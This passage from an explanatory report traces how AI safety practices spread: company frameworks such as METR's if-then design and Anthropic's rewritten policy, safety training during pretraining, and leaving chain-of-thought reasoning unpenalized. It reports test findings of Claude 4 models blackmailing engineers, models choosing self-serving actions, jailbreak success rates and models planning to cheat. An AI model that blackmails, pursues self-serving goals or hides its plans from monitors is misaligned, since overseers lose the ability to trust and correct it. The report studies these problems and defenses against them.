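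Other developers may find a Risk Report harder to copy than a card. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the company's extensive reports and cards among the safety measures that have cost it commercially, and hopes that such examples will raise standards elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra of METR sees some of this happening. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle problems such as monitoring, since sharing such details privately is legally and socially difficult. But she finds that the documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to repeat the work, and that their claims are usually too imprecise to verify or disprove.

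METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Because one outside organization wrote about all four companies, readers can compare them without having to account for each company's different idea of what a report should contain.

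## Company safety frameworks and the copied template

A company uses a safety framework to settle part of a decision in advance, when it has no finished model to sell and less reason to argue that the danger is small. A Risk Report explains the decision after the company has made it.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks follow a design from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Applied to biological weapons, it works like this:

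1. Capability threshold: the company describes an ability that its current precautions could not handle, such as guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a weapon.
2. Evaluation: it regularly tests its models for that ability.
3. Required safeguards: once a model has the ability, users must be unable to get that kind of help from it, and outsiders must be unable to steal its weights.
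4. Pause: if the company cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security improves.

METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was keeping its commitments. It expected the design to appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe, because development would stop when tests showed a dangerous ability, and to people who thought that fear premature, because development would continue until then. Both groups were relying on tests that would catch the ability in time without constant false alarms, and METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building such tests.

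METR also foresaw that careful companies might slow down and be overtaken by careless ones, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could keep going if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

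### From one proposal to twelve policies

Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared. METR had already been discussing the idea with several parties, and credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on RLHF. OpenAI adopted a broadly similar Preparedness Framework within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024, and its first footnote cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI.

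That same month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, agreed to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again that December, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these companies published after the pledge, and at least eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR counted. The timing suggests that the pledge mattered more than any demonstration that the method worked, since nobody had yet published one.

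Companies that wrote their safety frameworks later could start from one of two METR drafts. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has blanks for the test scores, the responsible committee and the outside auditor. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is in the public domain and is available as PDF and Word files in English, French and Chinese. METR's index, *Published company policies*, describes both drafts as illustrative and not as recommendations. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says it built its framework with METR and SaferAI, another organization that works on AI risk management.

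### What the companies copied

OpenAI acknowledges some of its borrowing in footnotes to the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In one, it says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In another, it credits Meta with helping to inspire the criteria for deciding which dangers to track. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

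Meta later seems to have borrowed from OpenAI in turn. The introduction to the second version of Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, describes the safeguards Meta expects to need and "how we'll confirm internally and demonstrate externally" that they are enough. OpenAI's introduction has nearly the same sentence, with "show" in place of "demonstrate". Meta's framework also promises "preparedness reports", a term that recalls the title of OpenAI's policy.

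The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are similar in substance but worded differently. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. OpenAI refers to a "novice" with a basic relevant background, and Microsoft to someone with a science education. The companies may have copied one another or received similar advice from biologists. Their baselines differ, since OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI.

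METR's December 2025 comparison shows which parts of the design spread most widely:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
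| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Only seven of the twelve companies have both a capability threshold and conditions for halting development, the two parts of the if-then rule. Six have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The most widely copied safeguards are ones a company selling a chatbot would probably want anyway, while a third of the companies left out the halting conditions, which could stop them from building a model. Some of these omissions have an innocent explanation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote its policy mainly about harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, and halting development would be a strange way to address those. That doesn't explain the omission at xAI, whose policy covers loss of control and weapons.

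METR counts whether a framework includes an element, regardless of how firm the commitment is. A company that will halt development under precise conditions counts the same as one that reserves the right to consider halting.

### Scores from 8 to 34 percent

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a more demanding test of firmness. It graded the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

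The researchers also combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all these best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. For example, if one company scores 60 percent on the first of two equally weighted criteria and nothing on the second, and another company does the reverse, each averages 30 percent. A company that copied the better half of each policy would score 60 percent.

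| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though governance practices should be the easiest to copy. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or ask its internal auditors to check compliance without any advance in AI research, and other industries have done so for decades. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies have a reason not to copy these practices, because officers and auditors can object to a launch. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the low scores. Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause, and leave unclear who has the final say.

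The 54 percent figure probably overstates what a company could easily have achieved. Grading involves judgment, and the highest of twelve slightly unreliable grades will tend to be too high. Some practices may also suit only some companies. Most of the companies published their frameworks within a few months of each other, so they could not have copied everything from their peers. They have had time to do so since, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

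The low scores also depend on the benchmark. Stelling and several colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its policy, and one of them had helped develop the standard they applied. They acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field and that they assessed only documents. A company might do much more or much less than it promises, so the study cannot show decoupling, in which a company adopts a practice on paper but its daily work stays much the same.

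The best evidence against decoupling comes from Anthropic. To meet its own requirements for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, it built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated this set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. The company says its policy made these safeguards a priority. That is its own account, but the classifiers are a real and expensive change to its products, and some other developers have since built similar ones.

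### How the template became a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, but the law does not say where the thresholds should be. The law's fines can apply when a company breaks its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks, according to Anthropic.

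The European Union's Code of Practice requires more. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies that follow the voluntary Code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and keep the risk below that level, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risk is acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). This amounts to a duty to pause when the risk is too high, though each company largely sets the acceptable level itself.

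By August 2025, METR had a new edition of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which drew mainly on the EU's Code. The Code asks for a framework much like those that companies had earlier based on METR's idea. A company that starts from this draft is adapting a legal text, whether or not it agrees with the if-then design.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep two documents. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code in May, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. The split makes sense for a company that wants to keep its policy short, but it may also leave the more ambitious promises in a document that regulators find harder to enforce.

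### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had started the trend. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version, 3.0, contains no such commitment. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but protecting model weights from state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did.

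Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had been slow to act and had turned toward economic growth, and that it could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

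Anthropic's other reason was that thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

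If competition is the problem, an agreement or a law that binds every company would solve it without changing the if-then design. But every company bound by the law would still face the same uncertainty if nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. To address this second problem, Anthropic stopped listing the controls it would need at each future level and instead asked for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This is more flexible, but the company concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

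The promise had always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover a rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

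Critics object that Anthropic let that impression stand. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, share part of this concern. They think the old promise made it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a powerful warning to governments. They also worry that companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken them without offering anything in return. They add that if the real obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

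On balance, though, they prefer the new version. They see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Invoking the clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger rivals already posed. But under the new policy, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, as long as it explains its reasoning in a Risk Report.

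Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is a serious weakness of any if-then rule in which the same company runs the tests and must act on the results. Dropping the obligation makes it easier to be honest, but it also defeats much of the threshold's purpose. Giving the decision to an outside body would have addressed the incentive while keeping the obligation, although Anthropic says that no well-established organizations yet do even the more limited job of reviewing its reports.

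### The policy at version 3.4

Anthropic made four smaller updates to its policy by July 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as finding unconventional ways to protect model weights. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and grades its own progress toward them.

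What remains of the promise to pause depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
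| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two rows do not cover a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, the situation Anthropic was worried about when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so.

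"Highly capable" also has a demanding definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and set it on course to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

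The July update clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only kept progress from slowing. For example, progress might have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help but stayed at ninefold with it. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, since 3 × 3 = 9, but overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic's reasoning is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and this case is weak evidence of that. But the clarification makes the threshold harder to cross, and both the commitments to delay and the requirement for a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report depend on that threshold.

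Anthropic's policy contains a milder form of METR's 2023 escape clause. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's AI systems to be high and relies partly on its rivals' conduct to justify proceeding, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. METR had proposed this kind of disclosure as an emergency exception, but it is now a standard procedure in Anthropic's policy.

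### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors to its safety framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the clause applies only if overall risk does not increase.

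The new rule also differs less from the old one than it seems to. Under OpenAI's first framework, as quoted in the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version rates models by ability, before safeguards, and allows OpenAI to release a "High" model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated "High" under the new system could therefore have scored "medium" under the old one. For "Critical" models, OpenAI still says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

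Meta's changes are harder to classify as a retreat. In version 1.1 of its policy, Meta said "we will stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk (Meta). In the second version, online by May 2026, Meta instead says that development will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which would still mean stopping if they don't. However, the new version requires security for critical models only as far as is "commercially practicable".

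Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. The old ones applied when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could have declined to apply them if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Most of the new ones apply when a model would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers it covers. A count of abandoned promises would include the dropped sentence about stopping but neither of these changes.

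Competitor clauses can undermine safeguards even when every company applies them honestly. Suppose five companies have models that could help with a biological attack, and an attacker needs only one poorly protected model. The first company to relax its safeguards creates most of the danger. The second adds only a little, because the attacker already has what they need, and the third adds less. Each later company can truthfully say that it has barely increased the overall risk. Once all five have relaxed their safeguards, a company that restores them alone will lose some customers and make almost nobody safer.

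This is the same kind of lock-in that kept railways on their neighbors' gauge. Strong safeguards can be just as stable if every company has them and none wants to create the first weak point. Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals supports that outcome, but applies only if all the relevant rivals are careful. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead them to weaken their standards together. No company is known to have invoked such a clause in the way the example describes.

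### Whether the template displaced anything better

Companies had other designs to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists capability thresholds as one of several types. The most ambitious type is a numerical limit on risk, like those regulators use in other dangerous industries.

A company could use such a limit to work out how strong its safeguards have to be, whereas a capability threshold only triggers "stronger" safeguards without specifying how strong. Suppose that ten groups a year would seek a model's help with a biological attack, and that its help would raise each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. Without safeguards, the model would add 0.2 expected attacks a year. If the company had set a limit of 0.01, its safeguards would need to block 95 percent of the requests for help.

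All of these inputs are guesses, though. Even after a laboratory trial, Anthropic could not establish whether its models gave significant help, so companies could not have credibly estimated the resulting attacks in 2023. Numerical limits were therefore not a workable alternative when companies adopted the template. Companies could still have stated at least roughly how much risk they would tolerate, but all twelve scored below 25 percent on this. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical test scores, which are easier to check, but a score on a biology test does not measure the probability of harm.

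Frameworks helped spread another alternative, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The second version of Anthropic's policy borrowed from the method in 2024, and METR's draft for less advanced developers requires an approved safety case before a company trains a much larger model. The third version of Anthropic's policy relies even more on safety arguments, although it dropped a commitment to produce one when a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

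The template's narrowness is a clearer drawback. Most policies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has listed. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends that frameworks address dangers that are severe, have a credible path to harm, go beyond what existing tools allow, and may be immediate or irreversible. These criteria closely resemble OpenAI's and Meta's. They help a company concentrate on the worst outcomes, but they could exclude a very large harm that builds up slowly.

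Licensing, which would require developers to get a government's permission to train or release a powerful model, is the hardest case to judge. METR wrote in 2023 that it did not intend frameworks as a substitute for regulation, and it strengthened this passage a month later after readers objected. Supporters of stricter rules can point out that the American laws that followed mostly require companies to describe and obey their own policies. But there is little sign that Congress was close to adopting licensing and changed course because companies had frameworks. Anthropic's account, that the government was more interested in growth, explains the absence of licensing at least as well.

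The frameworks probably made the existing laws easier to pass. By 2025 legislators could require something that a dozen companies had already published, which made it hard to argue that the task was impossible. The laws also carried over an unsolved problem from the frameworks. A later note in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* says that nobody knows how to write such a policy so that it is neither far too strict nor very weak. California left that problem to the companies, so when a company reduces what its framework requires at a threshold, its legal duty to follow the framework becomes weaker too.

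## Safety training during pretraining, a rival that was slow to be taken up

Safety frameworks spread before anyone had shown that they worked, whereas safety training during pretraining, a rival to preference training, spread slowly despite early evidence in its favor. In February 2023, Korbak, Shi and colleagues reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model avoided offensive text much better if its developer trained it to do so during pretraining instead of correcting it afterward. Three years later, Sam, Goyal and colleagues wrote in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) that most production systems still relied on methods applied after pretraining. If post-training drew people and money away from other safety work, research on pretraining is a good place to look for the effect.

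### Marking text as good or bad

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate whatever it reads, including insults. Deleting the bad text is the obvious remedy, but it leaves less to learn from. Korbak and colleagues compared deletion with four other methods, and the best overall was conditional training, which keeps the bad text and labels it:

1. A small classifier scores each sentence of the training text for offensiveness.
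2. A program puts a "good" marker before each sentence that scores well enough and a "bad" marker before each of the rest.
3. The model learns to predict the marked text in the usual way, and so learns what kind of sentence follows each marker.
4. When someone uses the model, the software begins its output with the "good" marker.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sentences are offensive and the classifier catches 18 of them. A model that imitates the unmarked text well will write an offensive sentence 2 percent of the time. Only 2 of the 982 sentences the classifier marks "good" are offensive, so a model asked for good text will write an offensive sentence about 0.2 percent of the time. That model was still trained on the 18 sentences the classifier caught and can learn other things from them.

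Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The marked models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests, though a version trained to write tidier Python was worse at solving programming problems.

To test whether later correction would work as well, the researchers trained models normally on the same data and applied the feedback only during the last half or last tenth. In a test of how often models revealed personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with the best correction over the last half, and 0.0023 over the last tenth (lower is better). Even a tenth was more than in the earlier studies they cite, which had spent under 2 percent of training on this kind of correction. It also took ten rounds of attack prompts to make the model trained with markers throughout leak as much as the corrected model did after one.

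A company considering conditional training in 2023 had reasons to hesitate. The models tested had 124 million parameters, about 1/1,400 as many as the largest InstructGPT. The comparison also left out RLHF, because the researchers' own attempts at reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training. And the markers made text less offensive but didn't teach a model to follow instructions, so conditional training could have replaced only part of preference training, and the company would still have needed post-training.

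At least one large developer did adopt the technique. Google used markers on a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, released the same year, and got good results on toxicity, as Korbak and colleagues noted in the final version of their paper.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took the idea further with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rated web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5. An AI model rewrote the milder ones to add context. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation to a child. The worst ones became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and essays about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning marker at scattered points in harmful text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure looks one step ahead and discards the half of the possible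 continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

Every version then received ordinary safety training, after which nearly all attacks failed. The differences between versions appeared after the researchers trained the models a little more on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. From the third row onward, each version adds something to the version in the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded |
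|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Pretraining only on safe text made the model less safe, probably because its training data had no examples of what it was supposed to resist. The timing of the warning marker also mattered, since about 30 percent of attacks succeeded when the researchers introduced it only in post-training. But the final improvement seems to depend on the search procedure, which anyone running a downloaded copy of the model could switch off.

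Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, then varied when they introduced the new material during pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the models that were safest immediately after pretraining were those trained only on safe text at first, with the new material added after 20 or 60 percent of the run. With the search procedure, introducing the material from the start worked better. A developer therefore has to decide how it will run the model before choosing when to introduce the material.

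### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can also keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models without biology text that might help someone build a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents, while a milder one used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

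The filtered models performed much worse on the removed topics and as well as before on unrelated tests. They still performed poorly on the missing subject after 10,000 steps of further training on it, about 300 million tokens. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot stop users from retraining them.

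The protection has a large gap, because the filtered models still used a passage containing the answer if someone put it in the prompt. A search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter had removed. A post-training defense helped against supplied passages, but no defense the researchers tried withstood both further training and a supplied passage together. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. That would explain why Maini and colleagues got a worse result from safe text alone.

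Data filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this pattern when it filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

Anthropic's published experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's advantage over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly. Choosing the filter was harder than expected because the classifier that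 did best on AI-written test documents made the filter useless when the researchers added it as a second check on real web pages.

Chen and colleagues also objected to conditional training because a model trained on dangerous instructions marked "bad" still learns them, and an attacker may be able to extract them.

### Writing about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested nostalgebraist's worry that warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They then asked the models questions drawn from writing on AI safety. Each question described a situation, such as the model designing its own successor, and offered one decent action and one self-serving one.

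| What the model read about AI | Self-serving choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51% |
| Almost nothing | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% |

The added stories, some written as news articles and research papers, made up only about 1 percent of the text. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of these questions, so the model had trained on material closely matched to the test. But on a second set of questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the stories lowered scores on general ability tests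 by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The most useful finding for a company with an existing model was that the stories worked nearly as well when added late. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training gave a final rate of 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for adding them throughout.

The post-training in this study was light, however, and included no reinforcement learning. In March 2026 a team led by Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2023 paper and by then at OpenAI, published a harder test, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The team trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same stories during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

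On the original questions, the good and bad stories still had opposite effects, though smaller ones. In more realistic chats, models trained on either kind behaved about equally well, and at least as well as one trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three were indistinguishable on average. The team left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, and it tried only one dataset. The study is still the best evidence on how the method fares at commercial scale, and it suggests that Tice and colleagues' large effect does not carry over to the behavior a company cares about most.

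### What the leading developers do now

Anthropic reports better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in tests. It concludes that Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about Claude's constitution before using example conversations and reinforcement learning. In experiments, training on such documents and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the gains from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

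The documents may also supply reasons for behavior that the training examples leave unexplained. In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model on identical examples of an assistant preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents saying that the assistant values affordable things, and the other on documents saying that it values American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

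In tests of harmful behavior by agents, training on documents and then on examples reduced the rate of such behavior from 68 to 5 percent in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training only on examples with written reasoning, a method based on deliberative alignment, reduced the rates less, to 48 and 14 percent. But with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well without the documents. Adding documents may therefore help less at companies that do a lot of post-training. Interest has still spread beyond Anthropic, and *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes trying the approach on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

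All of these stages of training on documents come after the main pretraining run, about which developers say little. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 still presents pretraining as the source of language ability and post-training as the source of values, and it mentions data filtering only in general terms. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. OpenAI has advertised for a researcher to design training data that reduces later risks, which shows interest but doesn't establish that it trains models this way. Developers may have adopted safety training during pretraining faster than the public record suggests.

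### Why uptake was slow

One way to separate merit from path dependence is to ask whether an obstacle would exist even if developers had tried pretraining methods first.

The cost of repeating a pretraining run would explain the slow uptake. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, which comes to $40,000 at $2 an hour. Each run used about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, is about 4,400 times as large and would cost roughly $175 million at the same rate. A company that is about to pretrain a model anyway can add markers cheaply, but it risks the whole run on a method it has tested only on small models. Korbak's team at OpenAI chose midtraining partly because it is easier to try safely, and so more likely to be adopted.

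Post-training is also easier to change late, whichever method came first. Anthropic discovered the blackmail problem after it had pretrained the models. Kutasov and colleagues later cut the rate of such misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4 from 22 percent to almost zero by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas.

Lost knowledge is also a drawback, but mainly of deletion. Markers and rewriting keep most of the information, so lost knowledge does not explain why developers were slow to try them.

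The shortage of tools looks more like path dependence. Most safety tests were designed for models that answer requests, so Maini and colleagues had to convert existing ones into unfinished texts for a purely pretrained model to complete. If the field had started with pretraining, such tests would already have existed. But one university-led team built them during a single project, so the shortage cannot have held back a large company for long.

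Evidence that safety training during pretraining works at scale was weak, which was partly a fair reason for its slow uptake and partly a result of path dependence. Caution about a result from a 124-million-parameter model was reasonable, and OpenAI's later experiment partly vindicated that caution. But only companies with enormous computing budgets could produce better evidence, and they already had a method that worked. This resembles Arthur's second example, in which the option with more room to improve never attracts the early adopters who would improve it.

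The delay is hard to explain by ignorance of the idea, because Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, already worked at Anthropic. The same few people kept returning to the idea. Perez later took part in Anthropic's filtering experiment and Bowman in its work on Claude's constitution, while Korbak contributed to *Deep Ignorance* before leading OpenAI's test. Yet the companies that employed them did not publish a pretraining experiment of this kind until August 2025. Post-training may have taken up their attention in between, or they may have reasonably judged that it would achieve more for the same effort. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which experiments the companies turned down, and none has published that.

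The case that post-training crowded out safety work in pretraining is strongest for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models. Filtering costs little, and post-training safeguards were never an adequate substitute because users can strip them out. In 2023 developers had less reason to filter, because models were too weak to give much help with a weapon. That justification had largely disappeared by 2025, when several companies were warning that their models might soon provide such help.

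## Leaving written reasoning unpenalized, a norm still forming

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now try not to penalize a model in training for what it writes in those steps. If a model is going to cheat, they want the plan to stay in the text, where someone can read it. Like safety training during pretraining, this practice began with published experiments, but it is newer and has spread faster.

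### Why the steps are worth reading

A model's written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, works like a scratchpad, as Hashim explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). A model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next word, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. In a simplified example, a model that can manage 10 dependent steps at a time needs to write down nine intermediate results to solve a problem that takes 100 steps.

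Models therefore have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. On easier tasks they often do so without needing to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider this tendency a less robust basis for catching misbehavior than the need to reason in text on hard tasks.

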